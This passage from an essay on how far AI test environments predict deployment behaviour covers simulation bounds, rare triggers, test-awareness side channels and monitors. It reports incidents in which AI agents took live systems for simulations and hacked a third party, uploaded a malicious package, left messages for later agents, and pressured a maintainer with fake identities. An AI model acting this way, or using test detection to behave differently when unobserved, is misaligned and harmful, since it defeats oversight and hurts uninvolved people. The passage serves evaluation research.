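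Bian and Abate apply this to a weather model in which humidity can take any value between 0 and 1. They cut the range into 1,000 slices and calculate the probability of two rainy days in a row within three days. The simplified model gives 0.3654, and the exact answer is 0.3658. The guaranteed error is much larger than the real one, at 0.006. (They print 0.003, because they use d = 0.001 where their own theorem gives 0.002.)

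Bian and Abate's bound holds if all members of a group are within d of each other, but it isn't enough for only neighbours to be that close. Suppose an evaluator has 101 servers with failure rates of 0 percent, 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 100 percent. Each is within one point of its neighbours, so merging neighbours repeatedly would put all of them into one group, including one that never fails and one that always does. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition in earlier work allows this, so two supposedly similar states can behave completely differently after two steps.

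*Approximate information states* give a different kind of bound. An *information state* is a summary of the history that is enough to predict the next reward and the summary's own next value, whatever action the agent takes. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can plan optimally using only this summary. If both predictions have small errors, the summary is an approximate information state, and a policy based on it falls short of the best possible reward by a bounded amount. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a similar result for agents that must prepare for the worst outcome and have no probabilities to work with.

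These errors also build up. Suppose the total reward still to come is always between 0 and 1, and the summary predicts rewards perfectly but predicts its own next value with an error of d. Over T steps, its estimate of the best achievable reward can then be off by as much as T × d, which is 0.5 in the example with 500 steps.

An information state can leave out much of what the agent sees. Subramanian and colleagues describe an environment with two independent parts, both visible to the agent, in which only one part affects the reward. The information state can omit the other part. A test environment built on it would show what reward is achievable, but it would not show what an agent interested in the omitted part would do, or reveal harms that the reward does not measure. Approximate bisimulation keeps both parts, which makes the model larger, but its bound applies to everything in the record.

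### Rare harms and probability ratios

Rare harms can be much more common in deployment than in testing, even when the total variation distance is small. Suppose an agent causes a serious data leak in one out of 10,000 test sessions, and the total variation distance between its test and deployment records is at most 0.01. The leak rate in deployment could be as high as 1.01 percent, about a hundred times the rate in testing.

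A bound on probability ratios gives a stronger guarantee. If no history is more than c times as likely in deployment as in the test, then no harm recorded in the history is more than c times as likely either. This is because the probability of a harm is the sum of the probabilities of the histories that contain it. With c = 2, a leak that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a test session has at most a 2 in 10,000 chance in a deployment session. The agent's policy contributes the same factor to a history's probability in both environments, so it cancels out of the ratio. The value of c therefore depends only on the two interfaces, and the bound holds for every agent.

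The ratios also multiply from step to step. In the table, the harm rate in the test is 1 percent. The middle column assumes that each outcome distribution is off by at most 0.001, and the last column assumes that no outcome is ever more than 1.001 times as likely in deployment as in the test.

| Steps | Highest harm rate in deployment, distance 0.001 per step | Highest harm rate in deployment, ratio 1.001 per step |
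|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.01% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 1.11% |
| 500 | 40% | 1.65% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

The ratio condition is much harder to satisfy. A ratio of at most 1.001 implies a distance of at most 0.001, but a small distance does not limit the ratio. If deployment can return a single error code that the test never returns, the ratio is infinite, however rare the code is. An evaluator can set such cases aside and still bound the harm rate. If the ratio is at most c except for histories with a total probability of η in deployment, the harm rate in deployment is at most η plus c times the test rate. The evaluator still has to estimate η, which depends on the agent and concerns events that never happen in the test.

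The ratio bound can hold even when a test overstates danger. Suppose half the test sessions run in an exact copy of deployment and the other half in a deliberately hostile version of it. The test and deployment records could be 0.5 apart, so an additive bound would be almost useless. But no history is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test, so harm is at most twice as common in deployment.

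### Triggers that are rare in tests

The opposite case is a test that contains too few of the situations that lead to harm. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include hardly any snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. More generally, the paper considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called *triggers*. A random input is a trigger with probability q in testing and a higher probability r in deployment.

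An evaluator who draws n test inputs sees no trigger with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and in that case the records of the safe and the unsafe model are the same. Let L be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, so that the two models' average losses in deployment differ by rL. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the loss in deployment, the average error is at least

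(rL / 4) × (1 − q)ⁿ

for one of the two models. The 4 is the product of two factors of 2. If the records are the same, the evaluator can only guess which model it is, and is wrong half the time. And an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two losses is off by at least half the gap.

For example, if q is 0.001, r is 0.5 and L is 1, the average error with 100 test inputs is at least 0.11 for one of the models. Finding the first trigger takes 1,000 inputs on average. Testing 2,996 inputs is enough for a 95 percent chance of finding one, and testing 4,606 is enough for a 99 percent chance.

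If an evaluator runs 2,996 independent test sessions and sees no harm, that is good evidence that the harm rate in the test is below 0.1 percent. If no history is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test, the harm rate in deployment should be below 0.2 percent. But if the situations that cause harm are 500 times as common in deployment, as in the example with q and r, the same result is compatible with a harm rate there of almost 50 percent.

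An evaluator who suspects that snow is a problem can test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore considers evaluators who choose their inputs, and constructs triggers scattered so randomly that no choice is better than any other. The chance of finding a trigger in n attempts is then at most nq. However, such triggers are on average no more common in deployment than in the test. Srivastava then has the deployment environment supply something like a secret password, so that triggers are common in deployment but still impossible to find in practice. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions and on the evaluator being unable to compute valid passwords. These constructions are worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

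### When the trigger is deployment itself

An agent that can tell a test from deployment can treat any sign that a session is real as a trigger. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, relates the possible change in behaviour to the mutual information I between what the agent observes and whether it is being tested. If losses lie between 0 and B, the paper's bound is

|average loss in the test − average loss in deployment| ≤ B√(2I),

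with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the observations carry no information about which environment they come from, the gap is zero. But the square root makes the bound rise steeply. With I = 0.01, the average losses can differ by 14 percent of B, and from I = 0.5 upwards the bound excludes nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 percent of B, I would have to be below 0.0000005.

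The proof assumes that test and deployment are equally likely beforehand, and that the agent acts only on its observations, with no other clue about which environment it is in. It also requires an action to cause the same loss in both environments, although the theorem as stated allows the loss to differ. For example, deleting a database could be harmless in a test and very harmful in deployment, so an agent that deletes it in both would have a large gap in losses even if I = 0.

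Nobody can calculate I for the long histories of a real agent. Santos-Grueiro instead trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the relevant cue from the model's internal activity, and trains the model to make the probe fail. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cue was whether the prompt described the user as a scientist or a flat-earther. As the training pressure increased, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance, but the model kept telling flat-earthers that the Earth is flat until the pressure was about twice as high. This suggests the model could still use information the probe had missed.

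### What a discriminator proves

A simpler approach is to show a *discriminator* (a model or a person) one test record and one deployment record in random order and ask which is from the test. If the discriminator is right with probability A, the total variation distance between test and deployment records is at least A − 0.5.

To see why, call the distance t. Let u be the probability that the discriminator picks the first record when the test record comes first, and v the probability that it does so when the deployment record comes first. Its accuracy is then 0.5 + (u − v)/2. Switching the order replaces both records, and each replacement changes the probability of any answer by at most t. So u − v is at most 2t, and A is at most 0.5 + t.

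An accuracy of 75 percent therefore proves a distance of at least 0.25. This must be the true accuracy, which can differ from the accuracy measured on a sample. Being right on 60 pairs out of 100, for example, is only two standard errors above chance. If the discriminator instead sees single records, equally likely to come from either environment, the same accuracy proves a distance of at least 0.5, because Bian and Abate show that the best possible discriminator is right with probability 0.5 + t/2 at distance t.

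The true distance can be larger than the proven one. Given one pair of results from the two-state server and one from the fair coin, the best discriminator identifies the coin 66 percent of the time. This proves a distance of at least 0.16, but the true distance is 0.32.

If a discriminator does no better than chance, that doesn't put an upper limit on the distance. A discriminator that guesses by coin toss is right half the time even if every test record has the word "test" at the top. A language model used as the discriminator might also miss a pattern in the timestamps that a simple statistical program would find, and an agent in the test could find that pattern.

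Even a perfect discriminator can judge only the records it receives, and those depend on the agent that produced them. For example, if an agent does nothing but run the tests once per session, no discriminator can determine from that agent's records whether the fair coin has replaced the server.

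## What happens when something that matters lies outside the interface?

The guarantees so far all concern records of actions and outcomes. They can fail if the agent notices something the evaluator left off the list of outcomes, if harm doesn't appear in the record, or if the environment reacts to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Some of them also fail when several agents act at once and know about one another.

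### Cues that nobody listed

Suppose a stand-in for a live service returns the right text with the right probabilities, but slightly too fast. In deployment, 50 percent of replies take longer than half a second, compared with 40 percent in the test. After one reply, an agent that can measure delays and considers both settings equally likely can guess which one it is in with 55 percent accuracy. If it instead sees 100 replies with independent delays and guesses "deployment" when at least 45 are slow, it will be right about 84 percent of the time. Santos-Grueiro warns that weak cues can add up in this way, and lists formatting, tool access and what the system remembers among the possible sources.

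In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described an internal research model that misread such cues and acted on them during a hacking exercise. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet within reach. When its target machine shut down, the model ran tests to find out whether the network was real. A genuine security certificate suggested that it was, but a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model judged far too fast for a real connection. It also raised the possibility that the date, June 2026, meant it was in a replica set in the future. It concluded that the internet was a sealed copy, attacked several neighbouring machines and got into one, which belonged to an unrelated third party.

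Later in the session the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the session from that point, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5 percent of replays. It always backed off if they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never if the statement was that the internet was simulated.

Other agents may notice a cue and carry on anyway. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to a public software library. The researchers replayed the decision with a tool's output edited to look more like the real internet. The edit raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without the edit. An evaluator who knew this in advance could ignore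 the cue when testing Mythos 5, but a guarantee for every agent has to cover the research model too.

Memory between sessions is another channel that evaluators can overlook, because each session in the theory starts fresh. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The runs were not independent, so an evaluator could not have treated them like the 2,996 independent sessions in the earlier calculation about rare harms. Under the theory, the whole series of runs counts as one session.

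To restore the guarantee, the evaluator has to count the cue as part of the outcome and reproduce its probabilities. If the cue is a delay, the test can run faster than deployment only if the agent has no way to tell the time except a clock that the evaluator controls. Even then, every log, file date and certificate has to agree with the false clock.

Another repair is to remove the cue from both settings, for example by holding every reply until two seconds have passed, but this slows the live service for everyone. Network access is harder to handle. AISI is building finer controls on what agents can reach, which it hopes will preserve realism, but an agent could still notice any blocked site that isn't also blocked in deployment.

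An exact copy also has to keep whatever makes deployment look fake, such as a fast reply or a surprising date. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A request to do high-stakes safety research might make a model suspect a test, but if the same requests are equally common in deployment, the model should be just as suspicious there.

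### Harm that leaves no trace in the record

When an action has effects outside the interface, a test can correctly predict how often an agent takes the action but miss those effects. Suppose an agent uploads a faulty package to a public library and receives the reply "upload complete". In deployment, there is a 30 percent chance that a stranger installs the package and loses data, and the agent never hears about it. The sandbox gives the same reply but has no strangers. Because the two interfaces are identical, every agent uploads the package equally often in both. An agent that uploads it in 2 percent of sessions harms someone in 0.6 percent of deployment sessions and in no test sessions.

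Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents whose goals depend on things they do not perceive. For example, a woman in Dominica might give money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. The usual theory of learning from rewards assumes that the agent perceives its reward at every step. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) also question this assumption in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. Kosoy gives an extreme case in which two states of the world have different rewards but no observation could ever distinguish them. The agent should then take opposite actions under two different theories of this world, and no amount of experience can give it evidence for one theory over the other.

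For a test to predict harm, it must preserve the *joint* distribution of histories and harm. Write z for the harm, whether or not the agent observes it. The evaluator then needs

p(y₁, …, yₜ, z | a₁, …, aₜ)

to be the same in both environments. The proof of the identical-interface result then works as before.

A test environment must match how outcomes and harm occur together, not just how often each occurs. Suppose an agent that has to free up space sees a disk labelled "idle" or "in use" with equal probability, and can wipe it or leave it alone. In deployment, wiping the disk destroys someone's work exactly when the label is "in use". A carelessly designed test decides the harm by coin toss, so wiping does damage half the time whatever the label. The labels and the harm from wiping still each occur with the right frequency.

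| Agent | Harm in deployment | Harm in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always wipes | 50% | 50% |
| Wipes only idle disks | 0% | 25% |
| Wipes only disks in use | 50% | 25% |

The test makes the careful agent and the destructive one look equally harmful.

One repair is to simulate the people who might be harmed, but another often takes fewer resources. If the evaluator knows the probability of harm given each history, the test does not need to contain the harm. The evaluator runs the agent in the sandbox, assigns each record its probability of harm and averages these probabilities. In the upload example, every record with an upload scores 0.3 and the rest score zero, which gives the correct rate of 0.6 percent.

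Those probabilities are hard to find. Anthropic ran a monitor on the record of the research model's break-in. When the monitor was given only the instructions, the model's actions and the replies, it flagged nothing, perhaps because it is hard to tell from the record alone that the model had harmed anyone.

Kosoy's own fix is to let rewards depend only on differences that some experiment could reveal. Kosoy proves that for every such reward, there is an experiment whose result gives the right value on average. But the experiment may be expensive or destructive. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the paperclips, but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins them. An evaluator has more options than the agent and could ask the owner of a damaged system what happened, but asking takes time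 and requires a real owner.

Harm can also come about through people. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model must contain to be informative about one argument that powerful AI would cause human extinction. In that argument, an AI might get around its restrictions by acting through humans or organisations. To capture this route, a model needs other agents that react flexibly, which "a perfect simulation of the world, except with no humans in it" lacks. The model must also allow for an outcome that represents extinction, and it must not simply label actions as harmful, as it would if the agent chose between buttons marked "help" and "harm".

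These conditions concern one argument about extinction, but the point about people applies to smaller harms too. In the most serious of AISI's runs, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. A perfect copy of the project's files would not have shown whether the pressure worked if it had no maintainer who could refuse or give in. Kovarik and colleagues add that each condition makes a model considerably more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyse.

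### Environments that respond to the policy itself

Even a complete list of outcomes and harms is not enough if the environment reacts to what the agent would have done in other circumstances or to how the agent decided.

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one closed box, or take the closed box and a second box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 into the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about either kind of agent. The average payoffs are:

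- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Now suppose a test environment has no predictor and fills the closed box at random half the time. An agent that takes one box averages $500,000, and an agent that takes both averages $501,000. An evaluator would prefer the second agent for the extra $1,000, even though it averages $979,000 less in deployment.

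Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in them. But philosophers agree on the averages, which are what an evaluator needs to predict earnings.

The evaluator could try to repair the test by filling the closed box after the agent has chosen, with probability 0.99 if it took one box and 0.01 if it took both. This is an ordinary environment that gives both agents the right records, but it fails for an agent that decides by tossing a coin. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor that reads the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p, a predictor with 99 percent accuracy predicts "one box" with probability 0.98p + 0.01. For the coin-tosser this is 0.5, so the closed box is full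 half the time, whichever way the coin lands.

| Environment | One box | Two boxes | Coin toss | How often the coin-tosser takes one box and finds it full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 | 25% |
| Box filled at random | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 | 25% |
| Box filled after the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 | 49.5% |

No ordinary interface can match the predictor for every agent, because it would have to give a single probability that the box is full when the agent takes only one box. That probability would have to be 0.99 for the first agent and 0.5 for the coin-tosser.

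With these amounts, taking one box pays more on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent, which is barely better than chance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a prize of $10 instead of $1 million, which raises the threshold to 55 percent. Its learning agent consistently found the better policy both above and below that threshold.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that simulate the agent to decide its reward. In one, the agent gains 1 if it would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been zero, and loses 1 otherwise. Two agents could take the same actions after the same histories and receive opposite rewards, because only one of them would have acted differently if its past rewards had been zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces problems like Newcomb's to environments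 containing something else that behaves like the agent, such as a very similar agent or a good enough model of it.

AI agents may already face a milder version of this when monitors read their reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could also read the model's reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated. That monitor reviewed finished records, so it did not affect what the model saw. But if such a monitor can block actions as they happen, two agents that issue the same command may get different replies because they gave different reasons for it.

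The fix here is to count the written reasoning as part of the action. The test then needs a monitor that responds to any reasoning as the deployed one would, so a simple keyword filter could not replace a language model. A developer who owns the monitor can run the same one in the test, which takes computing time but requires no new knowledge.

If the environment includes a predictor, the evaluator could treat the agent's whole policy as an action that the agent submits at the start. The theorem then holds again, but the interface needs an entry for every possible policy. The task is easier if the predictor uses only one feature of the policy. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent chooses before it sees what is in the box, so the evaluator can run a first batch of sessions to measure the fraction p in which the agent takes one box, and then fill the box with probability 0.98p + 0.01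 in later sessions. If the predictor inspects the model's internal workings in ways that nobody outside can reproduce, the only faithful test uses the predictor itself.

### When several agents know about one another

The identical-interface result extends to groups of agents. If two environments give the same joint probabilities for everything the agents see, given their actions, any group of policies produces the same records in both. The proof needs one policy factor for each agent. Blackwell's conclusion that better information never hurts does not extend to groups, because although an agent can ignore a signal, it cannot make the other agents behave as if it had never received one.

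The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the point about insurance in 1971. In a simple version, two farmers know that one of them will earn 100 this year and the other nothing, with equal chances. Each values an income at its square root. If they agree to share, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth √50 ≈ 7.07. If a reliable forecast reveals the unlucky farmer before they sign, the lucky one refuses to share, so one income is worth 10 and the other 0. Before the forecast, each farmer can then expect only 5 on average, so the forecast makes both worse off in expectation. Neither would have objected to the forecast if it had come after they signed.

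A test environment that showed its agents a shared status report too early could make cooperation look harder than it is. Shared information can leave everyone worse off even when no insurance is involved, and *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* gives an example. Two players guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, and otherwise the one who is right gets $6. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best to name the opposite of the first player's guess, and each earns $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each earns $2. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) prove that a small increase in information can have negative value in almost any game, unless something restricts how the game may change.

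Economists have therefore looked for comparisons that suit particular kinds of games. An *information structure* gives the joint probabilities of all the players' signals in each state. M and N denote two such structures.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a defender and an attacker compete over a network. Marcin Pęski proved that M is at least as good as N for the defender in every finite zero-sum game exactly when the following two procedures can give the same information structure:

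1. Start with M and garble the defender's signal.
2. Start with N and garble the attacker's signal.

To see why this condition is enough, compare what the defender can guarantee itself in each structure. Garbling the defender's signal can only lower this amount, and garbling the attacker's can only raise it. So

value(M) ≥ value(M with the defender's signal garbled) = value(N with the attacker's signal garbled) ≥ value(N).

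If the players' signals are independent given the state, the condition means that the defender is at least as well informed in M as in N, and the attacker is no better informed in M than in N. A test that gives the defender an 80 percent report instead of a 65 percent one, and leaves the attacker's information unchanged, therefore gives an upper bound on what a defender can guarantee in deployment. If the test gives both sides better reports, that bound no longer holds in every game.

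In a game of *common interest*, all players receive the same payoff. Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya compared information structures by the best equilibrium payoff each allows in these games. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. For ordinary equilibria, M is at least as good as N in every common-interest game if the players can turn their signals in M into the signals in N by each garbling their own. They may use shared random numbers to do this, but they may not exchange signals.

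It therefore matters which agent receives a signal. Suppose one agent releases code and another keeps notes. A report on the server's condition is useful if it goes to the first agent, but it may be worthless if it goes to the second and the two cannot communicate. The team as a whole has the same information in both cases. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies Blackwell's theorem to teams of language models that answer a question by voting or debating. The team's answer is a garbling of everything its members know, so someone with all of that information could always do at least as well.

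For games in general, Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, consider every outcome that could arise in equilibrium if the players receive the given signals and perhaps others unknown to the analyst. An earlier version, *The Comparison of Information Structures in Games* (2013), shows that this set of outcomes shrinks as the given signals become more informative, in an order called *individual sufficiency*. M is individually sufficient for N if, for each player, someone who has that player's signal in M would learn nothing more about the state or the other players' signals in M from that player's signal in N.

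The set shrinks because each player's choice has to make sense given everything that player knows, and each additional fact can rule out a choice. *Relational Communication* (2019) notes that this explains Hirshleifer's result. An analyst must allow for average values anywhere from 5.00 to 7.07 if the farmers may or may not have heard the forecast, but only 5.00 if they have certainly heard it.

| Players | M counts as more informative than N if | Then |
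|---|---|---|
| One | The signal in N is a garbling of the signal in M | The player can do at least as well with M |
| Two opponents | Garbling the first player's signal in M can match garbling the second player's in N | The first player can guarantee at least as much with M |
| A team with one goal | Each member can garble their own signal in M so that together they reproduce N | The best equilibrium with M is at least as good |
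| Any | Each player's signal in N adds nothing to that player's signal in M | Every equilibrium outcome possible with M is also possible with N, if unknown extra signals are allowed |

The last row can support a safety argument. Suppose an evaluator shows that a harmful outcome cannot arise in any equilibrium when the agents know at least what the test tells them. Then it cannot arise in equilibrium in deployment if the agents know more there. The evaluator has to show this by analyzing the game mathematically, because running a few test sessions cannot rule out every harmful equilibrium. The argument also applies only to agents that play an equilibrium, whereas the identical-interface result covers agents of any kind.

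An evaluator testing one agent in a group can treat the others as part of its environment if their policies stay fixed. This does not work when a model is deployed with copies of itself, because replacing the model also replaces its partners. The environment then depends on the model's policy, as it does in Newcomb's problem. A test with fixed partners could therefore rank two models in the wrong order. To avoid this, the evaluator has to run as many copies of the model as there are in deployment.

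### What a larger interface costs

Adding the missing item to the interface makes the theorem hold again if the item's probabilities depend only on the actions so far, the past outcomes and the environment's own randomness. Whether the test still saves resources depends on how much of the discarded detail the new item brings back.

The deck of two red and two black cards, which needs only six states instead of 24 when the agent sees nothing but colours, shows the range of possibilities. Suppose the evaluator discovers that the agent can also measure how long each reply takes:

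- If the delay is random and unrelated to the cards, six states are still enough. The copy only has to draw a delay from the right distribution.
- If each of the four cards has its own characteristic delay, the agent can tell all the cards apart. The copy needs all 24 states, and there is no saving left.

Tracking harm can require a copy of intermediate size. Suppose the agent again sees only colours, but moving one particular red card injures someone out of sight. The copy must now track that card, which doubles the number of states to 12, even though no agent could notice the difference.

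How long a live service takes to reply may depend on what thousands of other customers are doing at that moment. To reproduce the delays exactly, the test environment would have to include those customers, whom the evaluator left out to save money. It may be cheaper to make the delays uniform in deployment, or to accept a test that is valid only for agents that do not measure the delays.

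## How much cheaper is a test built for a limited class of agents?

A test built only for agents that do not measure delays can run faster than deployment, but the evaluator has to know that the agent being tested is one of them. The more the evaluator assumes about the agent, the more of the environment the test can leave out, and the more the result depends on those assumptions.

### Agents with limited computing power

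The mildest assumption is that the agent cannot finish an astronomically long calculation. Suppose an online service has given each of 2⁶⁴ possible customer numbers a random 128-bit code, and returns the same code each time someone looks up a number. An exact copy has to store every code it has handed out. A smaller copy computes each code from the customer number and a secret 256-bit key, so it stores only the key.

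The total variation distance between the distributions of these two copies is almost 1, because a hundred codes contain 12,800 random bits and the cheaper copy can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ possible results. An agent that could try every key would nearly always know which copy it had, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, too many to try in practice.

*Computational indistinguishability* makes this idea exact. Take two families of distributions, Xₙ and Yₙ, where n measures size, such as the length of the key. They are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program D satisfies

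|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/p(n)

for every positive polynomial p and all large enough n. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, compares this to a coin in mid-air, which is random to most people but perhaps not to someone with precise instruments and a fast enough computer.

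The guarantee extends to interactive tests. If the agent, the simulator and the evaluator's check for some event, such as a data leak, are all efficient, together they form a single efficient program. If replacing true random bits with pseudorandom ones noticeably changed how often the check found a leak, that program could efficiently tell the two kinds of bits apart, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. The argument covers propensity claims as well as capability claims. It also holds over repeated sessions. Small differences in delay added up over 100 replies, but here the advantage from many sessions is at most the number of sessions times a negligible amount.

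Goldreich explains that such generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their existence is an assumption. The definition also concerns only "large enough" n, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that 256 bits are enough for a particular generator. People trust particular generators because experts have tried and failed to break them.

AI agents are now among those experts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that many programs use to generate pseudorandom bits. The attack did not affect systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects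 the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but their advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that the weaknesses are in public-key methods, which a simulator would not normally need. Still, an evaluator who assumes that no agent can break a generator may be testing the kind of agent most likely to break it.

Many simulators use much weaker generators. Python's default generator passes many statistical tests, but a short program can calculate all its later outputs from 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs. Goldreich warns that a generator that has passed some tests may fail a new one.

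### Agents with limited memory

Limits on memory are harder to exploit than they seem. The colour-count model of the deck with two red and two black cards becomes inexact at the fifth card, when it starts generating colours by coin toss. An agent that has forgotten the first card can still detect the error if it remembers the previous two colours, because the model sometimes shows three reds in a row and the real deck never does. Remembering one colour also provides some evidence, because neighbouring cards match a third of the time in the real deck and half the time in the model's coin tosses. Only an agent that remembers no earlier colour cannot tell the two apart.

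Even when the agent can't tell the model from the deck, an evaluator who relies on the model can be wrong about what will happen to the agent. Suppose this forgetful agent bets on red every time and never shuffles. It wins half its bets with both the deck and the model. With the deck it never loses more than twice in a row, but with the model it could lose five times in a row and run out of money.

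A general result avoids this problem by counting the memory of the agent, the evaluator's check and the rest of the simulator together. Suppose the total is m bits. Goldreich describes a generator that turns a seed of roughly m² bits into as many as 2ᵐ bits. If its output replaces truly random bits, the probability of any event that can be tracked with m bits of memory changes by at most 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 1,000, the seed has on the order of a million bits. The proof needs no unproved assumption, and the agent may do any amount of calculation between random bits.

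The construction starts with a sequence of truly random blocks and replaces every second block with a scrambled version of the one before it. A reader with little memory has forgotten too much of the first block to notice that the second depends on it. Each repetition halves the number of truly random blocks, until only one is left. That block and the list of scrambling rules form the seed.

The result requires that the agent sees each random bit only once, unless it stores the bit in its own memory. A coding agent that can save files or reread logs has much more memory than its developer might assume. If its memory is longer than the seed, the guarantee no longer applies.

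### Agents with a known goal

A test environment can be simplified much further if the agent pursues only its assigned task. Researchers usually study this case in a *Markov decision process*, an environment where the agent can see the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next reward and next state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five rules for merging states, from strict to loose. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises these rules. The table also covers Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience.

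| Merged states must agree on | Is the best plan in the merged model also best in the original? | Does Q-learning find a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and moves between groups, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The long-run reward of every action, under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The long-run reward of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its long-run reward | Yes | Yes, though its estimates may never settle |
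| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last rule can fail because states that call for the same action may not be equally good, and a planner that cannot tell them apart cannot aim for the better ones.

Walsh and colleagues give an example in which an agent crosses a grid. The state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values, and the agent can waste a step by raising either one. Raising the counter carries a penalty of 1, and raising the colour carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour. With d = 100, each position has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. The third rule removes the counter, which leaves 100 combinations. The fourth also removes the colour, because the best policy never changes it, and leaves only the position. But an agent that raises the colour by mistake gets a penalty between 1 and 100 in the original, and the smallest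 model can't reproduce this because it doesn't include the colour. To use the smallest model, the evaluator therefore has to know both what the agent wants and that it acts optimally.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact merging offers little when no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore study merging states that are only nearly equivalent.

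Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the evaluator choose exactly what a model has to preserve. The choice consists of a set of policies and a set of functions v that give each state a number, such as how good it is to be there. For a policy π and a state s, the model is used to calculate

E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where A is the action that π picks, r is the reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a discount on the future. Two models are *value equivalent* if they agree on this number for every chosen policy, every chosen function and every state.

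Suppose a value function assigns 0 to one state and 1 to another, and an action leads to each with equal probability. A model in which the action always leads to a state with value 0.5 is value equivalent for that function. If customer data has leaked in the state with value 0, the action causes a leak half the time in deployment and never in the test. The evaluator can rule out this model by also requiring value equivalence for a second function that is 1 after a leak and 0 otherwise.

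Each additional policy or function can only reduce the number of acceptable models. For example, in an environment with ten states, four actions and known rewards, it takes 360 numbers to specify how the state changes. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound which implies that four independent policies and five independent functions leave at most 200 of these numbers free. With ten independent functions, none are free and only the true model remains. Four policies are enough because, in each state, any other policy is a weighted combination of them. An evaluator who wants a model that works for every policy and every function therefore has to copy the whole environment.

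### The cost of showing that a feature is irrelevant

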